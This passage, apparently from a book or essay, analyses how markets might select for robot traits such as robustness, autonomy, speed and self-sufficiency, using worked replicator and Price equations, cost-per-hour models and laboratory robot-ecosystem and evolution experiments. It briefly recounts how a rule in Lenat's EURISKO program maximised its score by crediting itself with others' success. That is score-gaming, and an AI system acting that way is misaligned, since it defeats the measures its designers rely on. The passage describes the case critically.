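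Miller and Drexler used idealized markets in their comparison, in which theft is impossible and nobody can forge a trademark. They were thinking of markets among computer programs, where programmers can enforce such rules, and they presented many of their points as hypotheses to test. Real robot markets should fit the pattern less closely.

### The replicator equation

None of these arguments establishes how fast a trait spreads through a market. Suppose that 10 per cent of the cleaning robots sold this year run for 20 hours before a person has to free, charge or restart them, and the other 90 per cent run for 10 hours. Sales of the 20-hour design grow by a factor of 1.3 each year, and sales of the 10-hour design by a factor of 1.1.

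The replicator equation gives the share of each design in the following year:

new share = old share × w / w̄

Here *w* is the design's own growth factor, and *w̄* (read "w-bar") is the average growth factor, weighted by the designs' present shares. A design gains share whenever it grows faster than average. In this market the average is 0.1 × 1.3 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.12, so the 20-hour design goes from 10 per cent to 0.1 × 1.3 / 1.12, or 11.6 per cent. Repeating the calculation with total sales of 10,000 robots at the start gives these figures:

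| Year | 20-hour robots sold | 10-hour robots sold | Share of the 20-hour design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 1,300 | 9,900 | 11.6% |
| 10 | 13,800 | 23,300 | 37% |
| 20 | 190,000 | 60,500 | 76% |

The 20-hour design takes about 13 years to reach half the market. Sales of the rival design still rise every year, and after 20 years its maker sells nearly seven times as many robots as at the start. That firm could easily think its design was doing well.

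Only the ratio between the growth factors matters for the shares. If a recession cut both factors in half, to 0.65 and 0.55, both firms would sell fewer robots each year, but the 20-hour design would gain share exactly as fast as before. If the factors were 1.12 and 1.10, its share would take about 122 years to rise from 10 to 50 per cent. A small commercial advantage can therefore make hardly any difference during the life of a technology.

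The growth factors are inputs to the equation, so it shows how fast the 20-hour design spreads if it sells better but does not explain why it sells better. The equation also assumes that each design stays fixed, whereas robot makers usually change something in every new model.

### The Price equation

An equation that George Price published in 1970 allows for both kinds of change. It applies to the average of any measurable trait:

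change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

The symbols have these meanings in the robot market:

- **z** is the trait, here the hours between human interventions. Its mean at the start is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 hours.
- **w** is fitness, here the growth factor from the replicator equation, and *w̄* is again the average.
- **Cov(w, z)** is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if robots with longer intervals tend to leave more successors, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if there is no such tendency.
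- **Δz** is the difference between a successor model and the model it came from.
- **E(wΔz)** is the average of that difference over this year's units, with each unit counted in proportion to the successors it leaves.

The covariance is the average product of fitness and interval, minus the product of their means: (0.1 × 1.3 × 20 + 0.9 × 1.1 × 10) − 1.12 × 11 = 12.5 − 12.32 = 0.18. Dividing by the mean fitness, 1.12, gives 0.16 hours. If neither maker changes its design, market selection lengthens the average interval by about ten minutes in a year.

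Suppose engineers add 2 hours to every successor model. The redesign term is 2 × 1.12 / 1.12 = 2 hours, and the mean rises by 2.16 hours in total. Redesign accounts for about 93 per cent of the improvement, even though the better robot is gaining share as fast as before.

The redesign term can also work against selection. If both makers fit smaller batteries to save money, and each new model runs half an hour less than the last, the term is −0.5. The average interval then falls by 0.34 hours that year, even though buyers favoured the robot with the longer interval.

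Without redesign, selection cannot raise the average above 20 hours, because no robot on sale runs for longer than that. In this example, it would raise the average from 11 hours to 17.6 over 20 years. Its yearly contribution peaks at about 25 minutes, when the two designs have equal shares, and then shrinks as the 10-hour robots disappear. Engineers who added 2 hours a year would contribute 40 hours over the same period. Measuring only the shift in sales between designs would miss most of the change in a market like this one.

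Competition can also contribute to the redesign term, because firms can learn from the market. Nelson and Winter (2002), in *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics*, describe firms' skills and routines as shaped by both learning and selection. Engineers may have added the 2 hours because they saw the 20-hour robot selling well and expected longer intervals to bring in more orders.

The difficulty is clearer when one maker imitates another. If the maker of the 10-hour robot copies its rival, every robot sold next year runs for 20 hours and the mean rises by 9 hours. The selection term is still only 0.16 and the redesign term is 8.84, even though fear of losing customers could have caused nearly the whole rise. Alchian treated imitation as the market's version of heredity, but here it counts as redesign because the successor differs from the model it replaced.

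The Price equation separates a change in the mix of designs from changes made within each lineage. Other evidence is needed to find what caused the redesign, and one could get it from makers whose customers pay nothing extra for longer intervals. If those makers also add 1.5 hours a year, perhaps because batteries keep improving, then expected sales can explain only about half an hour of the 2 hours that other makers add. The comparison would work only if both groups could buy the same batteries and had similar engineers. The arithmetic can't settle the philosophical dispute over whether the foresight in such decisions makes "selection" the wrong word.

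### When market selection is weak or misdirected

Winter argues that a good theory of the firm should show when profit maximisation is a reasonable assumption and when it isn't. The same standard applies to the claim that markets favour robots with particular traits.

When a market has few competitors, buyers may have few designs to choose between. If one firm supplies every robot and sells a single model, the covariance is zero even if buyers want something better. With two firms, a factory fire or a bad loan at one of them can change market shares more than any feature of the robots does. Market histories are easier to interpret when many firms tried each design, because luck is then more likely to average out.

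A subsidy can cancel selection or reverse it. A government might support the 10-hour robot because a local company makes it. If the support raises that design's growth factor from 1.1 to 1.3, the two designs keep their shares and selection on the interval stops. If it raises the factor to 1.5, the share of the 20-hour design falls from 10 to 8.8 per cent in a year. The subsidised company may make good profits and pass Alchian's test, but it survives because it suits the government's aims.

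Selection can also go wrong when a product can score well without doing anything useful. Miller and Drexler give the example of EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat in which rules of thumb competed for computing time based on how interesting other rules rated them. One rule reached the maximum score by listing itself as a creator of whatever the program rated as interesting. Miller and Drexler proposed making rules pay for computing time in a currency they couldn't create, so that useless rules would run out of money. Money from customers puts similar limits on robot makers. But if a shop ranks robots by online ratings, a maker can increase sales by buying fake ratings without improving its robot, at least until customers notice.

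**Patents** slow the spread of a trait by blocking imitation. If the maker of the 20-hour robot has patented the feature that gives it its advantage, the design can spread only as the firm grows, and in the example it takes 13 years to reach half the market. Without the patent, rivals could copy the feature and bring it to every robot in a single model year. But the patent may also have given the firm a reason to develop the feature, so over a longer period it could either slow or speed the trait's spread.

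With **network effects**, a product becomes more attractive as more people use it, so a design's fitness depends on its market share. Suppose that each design's growth factor rises by 0.05 for every 10 per cent of the market it holds, because popular robots attract more repairers and accessories. At a share of 10 per cent, the 20-hour robot grows by a factor of 1.35 and its rival by 1.55, so the better robot loses market share. It would gain share only if it started with more than 30 per cent, the share at which the two factors are equal.

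Results like this are one reason many evolutionary economists reject Friedman's "as if" argument. *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change* (Nelson, 1995) objects that evolution may have no unique end point, so the outcome depends on the path taken. Explaining why one robot dominates would then require knowing which robot had the larger share early on, as well as which design suits buyers better.

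With **bundled traits**, the covariance is still 0.18 and the average interval still lengthens even if buyers of the 20-hour robot care only about its quieter motor. But the effect may vanish as soon as somebody sells a quiet 10-hour robot.

**Slow turnover** delays the spread of a better design among the robots in use. The table shows robots sold each year, but old machines stay at work after better ones appear. If every robot lasts ten years, the 20-hour design makes up 37 per cent of sales in year 10 but only 26 per cent of the robots in use. Owners who learn about reliability from machines they bought long ago will also be judging designs that the makers have since replaced.

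Finally, **conditions can change faster than designs**. Suppose the two growth factors swap every year, perhaps because the price of some battery material rises and falls. After two years both designs have grown by 1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43, and the 20-hour robot is back at 10 per cent. Selection is strong in each year, but its effects cancel over the two years. Alchian thought firms could not find the best choice by trial and error in such conditions, because they could no longer compare one trial with the next. A maker may scrap the moulds for a robot that sold badly last year, even though it might have sold well this year.

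## Calculations of what each trait is worth to an owner

The 20-hour cleaning robot gained market share because the example gave it the higher growth factor. In a real market, growth depends partly on how much a robot saves its owner. One can estimate how much each trait saves and compare that with its cost, as with the watchman's tougher body.

### Time lost to breakdowns

Engineers measure the benefit of robustness by a machine's availability, the share of time it is in working order. (McFarland used the same word for how much of a resource there is.) The formula is:

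availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF, the mean time between failures, is how long the machine runs on average before it breaks down. MTTR, the mean time to repair, is how long a breakdown keeps it out of work on average. A robot that runs for 50 hours between failures and takes 2 hours to repair has an availability of 50/52, or 96.2 per cent. If it ran for 500 hours between failures, its availability would be 500/502, or 99.6 per cent.

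Increasing the average time between breakdowns from 50 to 500 hours gives the owner about three and a half more working hours in every hundred. Another tenfold improvement, to 5,000 hours, would add only about 20 minutes. The 50-hour robot could also reach 99.6 per cent availability without breaking down any less often, if a technician could repair it in 12 minutes instead of 2 hours. A market that rewards availability may therefore favour robots whose parts snap out and in, even if they break down just as often.

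Robustness is worth much more where repairs are slow. If the nearest technician is two days away, the 50-hour robot works only 51 per cent of the time and the 500-hour robot 91 per cent. Robustness also matters more when robots depend on one another. Suppose ten robots that break down independently work in a line, which produces nothing unless all ten are working. With 50-hour robots the line runs 68 per cent of the time, and with 500-hour robots 96 per cent. A factory could therefore reasonably pay more for robustness than a householder would.

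Availability measures only lost time, but an owner also has to pay for repairs and for anything the robot damages when it fails. A delivery robot that stops on a level crossing therefore costs its owner far more than two hours of lost work.

### Paying for an attendant

A robot that needs less human help can save its owner more than one that breaks down less. Suppose, with invented figures, that robot A costs 4 dollars an hour to own and run, needs an attendant 10 per cent of the time and has an availability of 96.2 per cent. Robot B costs 5 dollars an hour, needs an attendant 1 per cent of the time and has an availability of 99.6 per cent. The owner pays for the robot and the attendant by the clock, but benefits only from the hours when the robot is in order:

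cost per useful hour = (robot's hourly cost + attendant's share of the time × wage) / availability

At a wage of 30 dollars, A costs (4 + 3) / 0.962, or 7.28 dollars, per useful hour, and B costs 5.32 dollars. The table also shows the costs at other wages and the cost of a person doing the whole job at the same pace without a robot.

| Hourly wage (dollars) | Person alone | Robot A | Robot B | Cheapest |
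|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 4.58 | 5.06 | Person |
| 5 | 5.00 | 4.68 | 5.07 | Robot A |
| 15 | 15.00 | 5.72 | 5.17 | Robot B |
| 30 | 30.00 | 7.28 | 5.32 | Robot B |

A person is the cheapest option at wages below about 4.64 dollars, robot A between 4.64 and 9.15 dollars, and robot B above 9.15 dollars. Competition could therefore favour the independent robot in one country and the dependent one in another where wages are different.

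Most of B's advantage at 30 dollars comes from needing less attention. Giving A the availability of B would save 25 cents per useful hour, while cutting its need for an attendant to 1 per cent would save 2.81 dollars. The two savings are hard to separate in practice, because a sturdier robot would also need less help from attendants, who spend some of their time freeing robots that have jammed or fallen over.

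The comparison also depends on how fast the robots work. If both work at half a person's pace, their costs per unit of work double. A person is then cheapest up to a wage of about 10.25 dollars and B is cheapest above that, so A is never the best choice. A cheap robot that needs a lot of help can sell only if it works fast enough to do the job for less than a person where wages are low.

However, an attendant can work remotely. If the attendant is in a country where the wage is 5 dollars, A costs 4.68 dollars per useful hour and B costs 5.07, even if the job the robot takes over would have paid 30 dollars locally. Cheap remote labour can therefore remove the reason to buy a more autonomous robot in the places where high local wages seem to favour it most.

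Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, already uses such attendants. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If all the vehicles were on the road at once, each could have an agent's attention 2.3 per cent of the time, which would cost 70 cents per vehicle-hour at a wage of 30 dollars an hour. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that about half of the agents are in the Philippines, and that they advise the cars without driving them. The count leaves out anyone who charges or cleans the cars, so it is a better measure of the cars' autonomy than of their self-sufficiency.

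Few other figures of this kind exist. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked autonomous vehicle makers about their remote operators and complained of a "stunning lack of transparency".

A robot that makes more of its own decisions may also make mistakes that an attendant would have caught. At a wage of 30 dollars, B saves 1.96 dollars per useful hour compared with A. If B makes one more serious mistake than A in every 1,000 useful hours, the saving disappears when each mistake costs more than about 1,960 dollars in damage or compensation. Autonomy is therefore worth most in jobs where mistakes do little harm, such as vacuuming, where the robot might clean a room twice.

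### The hours that share the price

The hypothetical robots cost 4 and 5 dollars an hour, but published estimates for real ones vary widely, partly because they include different costs. According to Jornal 24 Horas' *Robôs industriais podem custar de US$ 2 a US$ 40 por hora* (2026), the 2-dollar estimate from the consultancy Roland Berger covers energy, software, connection and planned maintenance, but not buying or leasing the robot. JPMorgan's estimates are 10 to 12 dollars, and early industrial trials can exceed 35.

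The number of hours a robot works makes as much difference. Agility Robotics, an American company, sells a humanoid robot called Digit that carries boxes in warehouses. Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026) takes Digit's costs from a securities filing: about 200,000 dollars for the robot, 20,000 for set-up and 36,000 a year for software and maintenance, or about 400,000 over five years. Agility assumes that Digit works 120 hours a week, or about 31,000 hours over that period, which brings the cost to about 13 dollars an hour. If it worked only one 40-hour shift a week, it would cost 38 dollars an hour.

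Leasing costs more. Khaberni's *أول موظف لا يطلب راتبا ولا إجازة.. حلم الشركات يتحول إلى واقع* reports a price of $8,500 a month plus $25,000 for set-up, or about $535,000 over five years. That works out to $17 an hour at the hours Agility assumes, or $51 an hour on a single shift. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, used a public filing and also calculated nearly $51 an hour for a single shift.

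Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour, rising by 5 per cent a year. Over 31,000 hours the worker would cost about $1.1 million, so the buyer would save about $670,000 by choosing the robot. On a single shift the worker would cost about $350,000, and the buyer would lose nearly $50,000. Agility claims that the purchase pays for itself in 1.1 years, but this leaves out the set-up and yearly fees. With those included, it takes about 1.4 years, still assuming 120 hours of work a week.

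Robustness and self-sufficiency are both worth more to a buyer who needs a robot to work long hours. A robot can hardly work 120 hours a week if it sits idle at night until someone plugs it in or picks it up. A buyer with only one shift of work needs both traits less, because staff are present whenever the robot is working and can service it after the shift.

All these savings are projections from the company that makes the robot. Huxiu found no project that had published its price, working hours, human interventions and actual savings together. A robot can also run for an hour and do much less than an hour's worth of acceptable work. At one logistics centre, robots from the Chinese company Robotera began at about 100 items an hour and took half a year of adjustment to reach a skilled worker's 1,200. At that starting pace, a robot costing 13 dollars an hour would cost about 155 dollars for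 each hour of skilled work it replaced.

### When to recharge and when to run flat

The attendant calculation counts charging as another chore that costs wages, but a robot that charges itself still loses working time while it travels to the charger and charges. For some jobs, that time is worth more than the work the robot could do later if it recharged. Wawerla and Vaughan's model calculates when recharging is worth the lost working time.

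Their robot starts with an empty battery at a charging site. It charges, travels to a separate work site, works, and either travels back to charge again or carries on until its battery is flat. If it runs flat away from the charger, it never works again. A second of work is worth 1 at the start and loses value by a fixed proportion every second after that. The quantities are:

- **β**, the discount factor, is the share of its value that work keeps from one second to the next.
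- **c** is the charging time, here 1,200 seconds.
- **d** is the travel time each way, here 85 seconds.
- **k1** is the rate of charging divided by the rate at which work uses energy, here 0.5.
- **k2** is the rate at which travel uses energy divided by the same working rate, also 0.5.

A second of charging therefore supplies half a second of work, and a second of travel uses as much energy as half a second of work. After setting aside enough energy for both trips, the robot can work for *w* seconds, and the whole cycle lasts *T* seconds:

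w = k1 × c − 2 × k2 × d = 600 − 85 = 515

T = c + 2d + w = 1,200 + 170 + 515 = 1,885

The first session begins after 1,285 seconds of charging and travel. Adding up the falling value of each second in it gives:

value of first session = β^(c + d) × (1 − β^w) / (−ln β)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the robot always returns to charge, each later session is worth β^T times the one before, because it comes one cycle later. The sum of this endless series is:

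value of always returning = value of first session / (1 − β^T)

If the robot runs flat instead, it can spend on work the energy that it would have used on the trip back. That gives it another k2 × d, or 42.5, seconds of work straight after the first session:

value of running flat = value of first session + β^(c + d + w) × (1 − β^(k2 × d)) / (−ln β)

The robot should do whichever is worth more. It should never stop at some point in between, because leaving early postpones work it could have done at once, and leaving late strands it on the road. It needs to decide only once, since value always falls at the same rate and so the same option is worth more in every cycle.

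At a discount factor of 0.9997, work loses half its value every 38 minutes. The first session is then worth 325, always returning to recharge is worth 751, and running the battery flat is worth 349. The robot should therefore return, and the ability to recharge is worth the difference between the last two values, 402, which is more than the first session is worth.

At a discount factor of 0.99 per second, work loses half its value every 69 seconds, so nearly all of its value is gone before the robot arrives. Running the battery flat is better because the next session, more than twenty minutes later, is worth practically nothing, but the gain is only about 0.2 per cent.

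With a fixed charge of 1,200 seconds, the two policies are equal at a discount factor of about 0.9984. When Wawerla and Vaughan also let the robot choose the best charging time for each discount factor, the better policy changed at 0.9979. In their simulation of an office robot, the change came at nearly the same point.

The model leaves out the price of the robot, and including it changes the result in many cases. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the robot has just enough energy to get home. If it stays, it gains 42.5 seconds of work, which after discounting is worth as much as 34.6 seconds of work done at that moment. If the robot costs $10,000, staying is worthwhile only if a second of work at that moment is worth more than $289, which might be true of a robot clearing air for trapped miners. For a disposable robot that costs $500, the threshold is about $14 a second.

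Wawerla compares the choice to the one between breeding once and dying, as Pacific salmon do, and breeding repeatedly. The biologist Cole calculated in 1954 that an annual species would gain no more by becoming perennial than by having one extra offspring per litter, which made it puzzling that so many animals live on to breed again. Charnov and Schaffer solved the puzzle in 1973 by showing that Cole had assumed adults and young survive equally well. Adults usually survive far better, so a grown animal is worth preserving. Wawerla thinks the analysis of breeding doesn't suit robots, which usually do not reproduce. But a working robot that would be expensive to replace resembles the grown animal, and its owner has the same reason to keep it going.

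With a discount factor of 0.9997, the first ten cycles, or just over five hours, provide more than 99 per cent of all the value the robot could ever produce. That suits a single emergency but not a cleaning robot, whose owner wants a clean floor next month about as much as today. An owner who discounts future income at 5 per cent a year has a factor so close to 1 that running the battery flat would never be worthwhile. Most robots on sale do such routine work, so the model supports self-sufficiency for most of the market and sacrifice for a small part of it.

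### How long to stay at the charger

A robot that returns to its charger still has to decide when to leave. Wawerla and Vaughan found that it should often leave before the battery is full, since every extra second of charging delays all the work that follows. In their simulation with a discount factor of 0.9997, the best charging time was 1,219 seconds according to the model and 1,170 according to the trials. Filling the battery would have taken 5,040 seconds, so the robot did best with it about a quarter full and would have gained nothing from a larger one.

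If the job has only one session, the best charging time has an exact formula. One more second at the charger delays the session by a second and lengthens it by k1 seconds. These effects balance when the last second of work is worth 1 / (1 + k1) as much as the first, which gives:

best charging time = [ln(1 + k1) / (−ln β) + 2 × k2 × d] / k1

For the simulated robot, this gives 2,873 seconds, close to the 2,880 that worked best in the simulation. The robot charges longer than in the repeated job because it can work only once.

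Wawerla and Vaughan's example of this formula contains an error. For a discount factor of 0.97, k1 and k2 of 0.5 and a travel time of 85 seconds, they give a best charging time of 86.6 seconds. The formula gives 196.6 seconds, and yields 86.6 only if the travel time is 30 seconds. After charging for 86.6 seconds, the robot would reach the work site with enough energy for less than a second of work and none for the trip back. In his thesis, Wawerla changed k1 to 1.0 and gave 107.756 seconds, which the formula does give for a travel time of 85 seconds. The error affects only the example, since the formula correctly predicts the simulated result.

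The rule for deciding *when* to charge can matter as much as the battery. In another part of the thesis, Wawerla simulated a robot that had to visit a series of places as quickly as possible and could recharge at a station or, more slowly, from its own solar cells. He compared these rules:

- **Fixed threshold.** The robot goes to the station when its charge falls below the amount it would need to get there from the most distant work site.
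- **Adaptive threshold.** It goes when it could not visit the next site and still reach the station.
- **Highest rate.** It looks ahead along its route and charges where it would gain energy fastest, a rule taken from models of how animals choose food.

In one example with five sites, the robot needed 6,955 seconds with the fixed threshold, 5,742 with the adaptive one and 4,544 with the highest-rate rule. The best possible plan took 4,446. With the highest-rate rule, the robot could complete about 50 per cent more rounds in a day than with the fixed threshold. On routes with 1,000 sites, where finding the best possible plan would take too long, the highest-rate rule was still better than the adaptive threshold by 14 per cent and the fixed one by 55 per cent on average.

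Such a rule is software, so including it in each additional robot costs almost nothing. Competition should therefore favour good decisions about energy even where it doesn't favour bigger batteries or tougher bodies. The advantage shrinks where chargers are plentiful, because a badly timed visit then does little harm.

### When the quickest robot wins

The discount factor also determines how much speed is worth to an owner. If a robot responds ten seconds sooner, its work is worth about 0.3 per cent more at a factor of 0.9997 and about 11 per cent more at 0.99. A faster sensor that saves this time but adds 5 per cent to the cost of a job would be worth buying only at the factor of 0.99.

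In some jobs only the first to respond earns anything, as when trading systems compete for the same offer. Responding a tenth of a second faster is then worth the entire fee if it changes who wins, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose two owners, like the rival courier companies, compete for 100 jobs a day at 1 dollar each, and their equally fast robots win 50 each. One owner rents a faster sensor for 20 dollars a day, wins every job and is left with 80 dollars. The other then has to rent one too, which returns each owner to 50 jobs, with 30 dollars left after rent. A second round of upgrades, for another 20 dollars a day, leaves them with 10 dollars each, and after a third both lose 10 dollars a day. Each upgrade is profitable until the other owner copies it. In such a market, robots could become faster than any customer needs, and the competition may end when one owner gives up.

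### When slowness saves money

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued that his field undervalues slowness. *Bio-inspired Slowness for Robotic Systems* takes as models the tree sloth and the slow loris, a primate whose resting metabolism is about 40 per cent of what is typical for a mammal of its size. Arkin proposed "SlowBots" that would live among crops, pruning plants and removing aphids. Slowness suits this work because the robot has to stay on duty for a long time with little energy, and plants change slowly compared with the time it needs to act. Slow movement also makes sloths hard for harpy eagles to notice, and Arkin suggested that surveillance robots could avoid notice in the same way.

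A robot that is always ready to react quickly uses energy even when nothing happens, because its sensors and computers have to stay on. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a robot's solar panel supplies an average of 10 watts and driving uses an extra 100 watts. If the robot mostly sleeps and wakes occasionally to look around, using an average of 2 watts, it can drive for nearly two hours a day. If it stays alert all day at 9 watts, it can drive for only 14 minutes. A robot that has to inspect a field of vines would do better to sleep most of the time, because it needs the energy for driving.

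The roboticist Magnus Egerstedt worked with Arkin on what he called a theory of slowness and applied it to SlothBot, a robot for monitoring forests. Georgia Tech reported that he wanted robots that could stay out for months, and that flying robots use too much energy to linger. He wrote in UCI News' *From Sloths to the Soul of UCI* that being fast is irrelevant or even risky in many applications. His example was the Mars rover Opportunity, which took 11 years and two months to cover the length of a marathon, an average of about 43 centimetres an hour.

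Egerstedt told Tech Briefs that in long deployments survival matters more than the robot's main objective. Wawerla and Vaughan describe an owner who doesn't care how long the robot lasts, but the two views apply to different jobs. Forest measurements next year are worth about as much as today's, so a robot that strands itself loses nearly everything it could have earned. Survival adds little in a rescue that will be over in ten minutes.

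A robot can be too slow even for slow-paced work. O'Brien and Arkin, in *Adapting to Environmental Dynamics with an Artificial Circadian System*, defined slowness relative to the surroundings. If an event unfolds over an hour, a robot that can always respond within five minutes copes easily, but one that needs 45 minutes will struggle. They proposed having robots predict regular changes, such as the daily cycle of sunlight, so that they could set out early. In simulation, this improved the performance and energy management of a solar-powered pest-monitoring robot. Prediction can therefore compensate for slowness when events are regular, but not when they are unpredictable, as rockfalls are.

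The case for slow robots still rests more on argument than on measured savings. Arkin's paper proposed a robot that he had not yet built. Velayudhan and Arkin (2017), in *Sloth and Slow Loris Inspired Behavioral Controller for a Robotic Agent*, measured energy use in simulation, but they compared ways of combining a robot's behaviours and did not test a slow robot against a fast one. Their runs lasted three simulated minutes and did not limit the robot's energy, so they can't show that slowness is worthwhile over a season.

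An owner of several robots can mix fast and slow ones. Arkin and Egerstedt considered such teams in *Temporal Heterogeneity and the Value of Slowness in Robotic Systems* (2015). Oei (2016), in *Assignment and pursuit in temporally heterogeneous robotic teams*, looked for the best mix by trading performance against energy use or money, and checked the results in simulation and on real robots. A vineyard might keep a dozen slow robots among the vines and one fast one to drive off birds. Such buyers would keep both designs in production, so the market would have no single best speed.

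### Conditions that favour or penalise each trait

| Trait | Worth paying for when | Not worth paying for when |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Repairs take a long time, one breakdown stops other machines, or the robot works around the clock | Technicians can repair the robot in minutes, or a replacement is cheap |
| Speed of reaction | Only the first to respond earns anything, or the work loses value within minutes | The surroundings change slowly or predictably, or staying alert uses energy that the robot needs for work |
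| Self-sufficiency | The work continues for a long time, human help is expensive or far away, and the robot costs a lot to replace | The job is short and urgent, or someone already on site can recharge the robot cheaply |
| Autonomy | Attendants' wages are high and wrong decisions do little damage | Remote attendants are cheap, or one mistake costs more than the wages saved |

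## Laboratory experiments with competing and evolving robots

Since the early 1990s, researchers have made robots compete for energy and bred robot controllers over many generations to test whether trial and selection would produce a robot that recharges itself. A calculation can show that such a robot benefits its owner, but not that it would arise through selection. Laboratories reward different things from markets, so it matters in each case whether a trait appeared because the experimenters asked for it.

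### The Brussels ecosystem

Luc Steels, an artificial-intelligence researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and McFarland began by reviving an experiment from the late 1940s, in which the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, that steered towards light and parked in a hutch to recharge. The Brussels version was a small vehicle made largely of Lego, with a battery, two motors and sensors for touch, light and infrared. It could find a charging station by its light. Steels recalls in *Intelligence with Representation* that this gave the robot no reason to leave the station, so he and McFarland gave it work to do.

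The arena contained boxes with lamps inside, which drew on the same energy supply as the charging station. When every lamp is fully on, the station has too little energy left to recharge a robot. A robot can dim a lamp by knocking repeatedly against its box, which leaves more energy for the station, but the lamp slowly brightens again. Steels called the lamps competitors and, in *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems*, parasites. Constructor University's *The Robot Ecosystem* describes dimming them as a job that robots do in return for energy.

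Invented figures can illustrate why one robot could not survive alone. Suppose 10 units of energy a minute flow into the arena, and the lamps use 9 of them when fully on. When a robot dims the lamps, their consumption drops to zero, then rises steadily back to 9 units a minute over the next ten minutes. A robot at the station uses 1 unit a minute to run its computer, and it must store 60 units before it can go out, dim the lamps and return. In those ten minutes a lone robot receives 55 units and uses 10, so it stores 45. After that the station supplies only as much as the computer uses, so the robot never reaches 60. If a second robot keeps the lamps dark, the first stores 9 units a minute and is ready in less than seven minutes.

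With weaker lamps that take at most 4 units, the lone robot would store 70 units in ten minutes and could manage by itself, so the robots' dependence on each other came from the settings. Steels explained in the magazine *Cabinet* that the experimenters could adjust how much energy the lamps used and how fast they recovered, and that they deliberately made it impossible for one robot to survive alone. *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents* (Steels, 1994) explains that otherwise one robot might stay on the station while its partner kept dimming the lamps until the partner ran out of energy. If each robot needs the other, it benefits from letting the other charge. However, the same paper reports that the system worked with one robot as well as with two, so the version Steels demonstrated apparently did not yet force the robots to cooperate.

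Steels programmed six simple behaviours. They all ran at once, and their effects on the motors added up:

- drive forward at a default speed
- back off and turn away after touching something
- veer away from obstacles that the infrared sensors detect
- steer towards blue light, which marks the charging station
- stand still while energy flows into the battery
- steer towards yellow light, which marks the lamps

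He also programmed two internal drives. A low battery made the robot respond more strongly to blue light, and a shortage of energy at the station made it respond more strongly to yellow.

The robots dimmed the lamps without a routine written for that purpose. A robot steered towards the yellow light, hit the box, backed off and steered towards the light again until the lamp was dim, so stronger lamps took more knocks. Parking emerged in a similar way, as the robot bumped into the sides of the station and tried again until it slid into place. It also left without being instructed to, because its default forward movement took over when little current flowed in, either because the battery was nearly full or because the lamps had taken the energy. Observers who didn't know the design thought the robots were cooperating, although Steels had programmed no explicit cooperation.

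This study demonstrated hand-designed behaviour rather than evolution, because Steels chose the behaviours and the strength of each himself, and the robots left no successors. The robots were self-sufficient within the arena and chose their own actions because he had built them to do so. The Lego prototypes were still of limited robustness, and the team was building a sturdier version that could run for days. The study shows that self-sufficiency can arise from a few simple parts, which should make it easier to find by trial and error.

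Later, the team let the robots adjust how hard they worked. A robot that finished charging with energy to spare worked slightly less in the next round, and one that found too little worked slightly more. Two identical robots could end up sharing the work equally, but sometimes one did twice as much as the other and came close to collapse. Steels traced the difference to chance. If one robot happened to push less effectively, its partner found less energy and worked harder. That left more energy for the first robot, which then worked even less.

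A buyer watching those two robots would probably conclude that the one that ran out of energy had the worse design, although both had the same hardware and software. Contests between robots therefore have to be repeated many times before anyone can attribute the result to the design.

### Selection inside a single robot

In the 1994 experiment, Steels supplied the attraction to the lamps himself. In *Discovering the competitors* (Steels 1996), a robot had to discover that it needed to fight the lamps to stay viable. Steels used an ecosystem modelled on the physical one and a mechanism that generated and tested variations in the robot's control processes. *A selectionist mechanism for autonomous behavior acquisition* (Steels 1997) describes the approach in simulation. The robot tries random links between its sensors, motors and internal drives, and selects among them as the pressure in the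 ecosystem increases.

This process has variation and selection, but it selects links within a single robot, and no other robot inherits them. The commercial equivalent would be software that improves itself in a customer's home. This would affect the market only if owners noticed the improvement and bought more of the robots, or if the maker copied the improved software into its next model.

In 1996, Andreas Birk, who also worked in the Brussels laboratory, presented a workshop paper on learning to survive. His *Robot Learning and Self-Sufficiency* (1998) reported that a real robot had learned to avoid obstacles and recharge itself, using its own energy level as feedback. One measure covered whole cycles of work and recovery, and so reflected the robot's efficiency. Birk argued that the robot also needed faster feedback, comparable to pain, which he took from short-term changes in energy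 use. A robot that is pushing against a wall needs this feedback immediately, not at its next recharge. Birk rewarded good energy management fairly directly, and avoiding obstacles, which is part of robustness, helped the robot manage its energy well.

A machine can survive in such an ecosystem without being self-sufficient, just as a robot can keep running if its owner brings it fresh batteries. The Brussels group later added a camera that could turn but not travel, so it could not reach the charging station and had to cooperate with the mobile robots.

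Birk later used the same behaviour-based approach to develop RoboGuard, a mobile security robot, with Holger Kenn. Constructor University's *Older Publications of Andreas Birk* lists several papers on it. RoboGuard was teleoperated, so a person took over some of the control that the experimental robots had handled themselves. One product is weak evidence about markets, but it shows that a method for building autonomous robots need not lead to a fully autonomous product.

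### Breeding controllers over generations

In other experiments, successful robots did pass on their control programs to later generations. Floreano and Keller review such experiments, most of them from their own laboratories in Lausanne, in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010). A robot's genome is a string of characters that sets the connection strengths in a small neural network, which turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. The first generation has random genomes and behaves aimlessly. The experimenters score every robot, pair the best genomes, recombine them and add random mutations to produce the next generation.

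| Experiment | Population and generations | What raised a robot's score |
|---|---|---|
| Driving through a maze | Three separate populations of 80, fewer than 100 generations | Moving efficiently without collisions |
| Returning to a charging area | One population of 100, 200 generations | Turning the wheels fast and staying away from walls |
| Predator and prey | 80 predators and 80 prey, in ten simulated runs of 100 generations and three runs of 25 with real robots | For predators, catching the prey sooner; for prey, escaping for longer |
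| Pushing tokens | 100 groups of ten robots | Getting tokens to a white wall |

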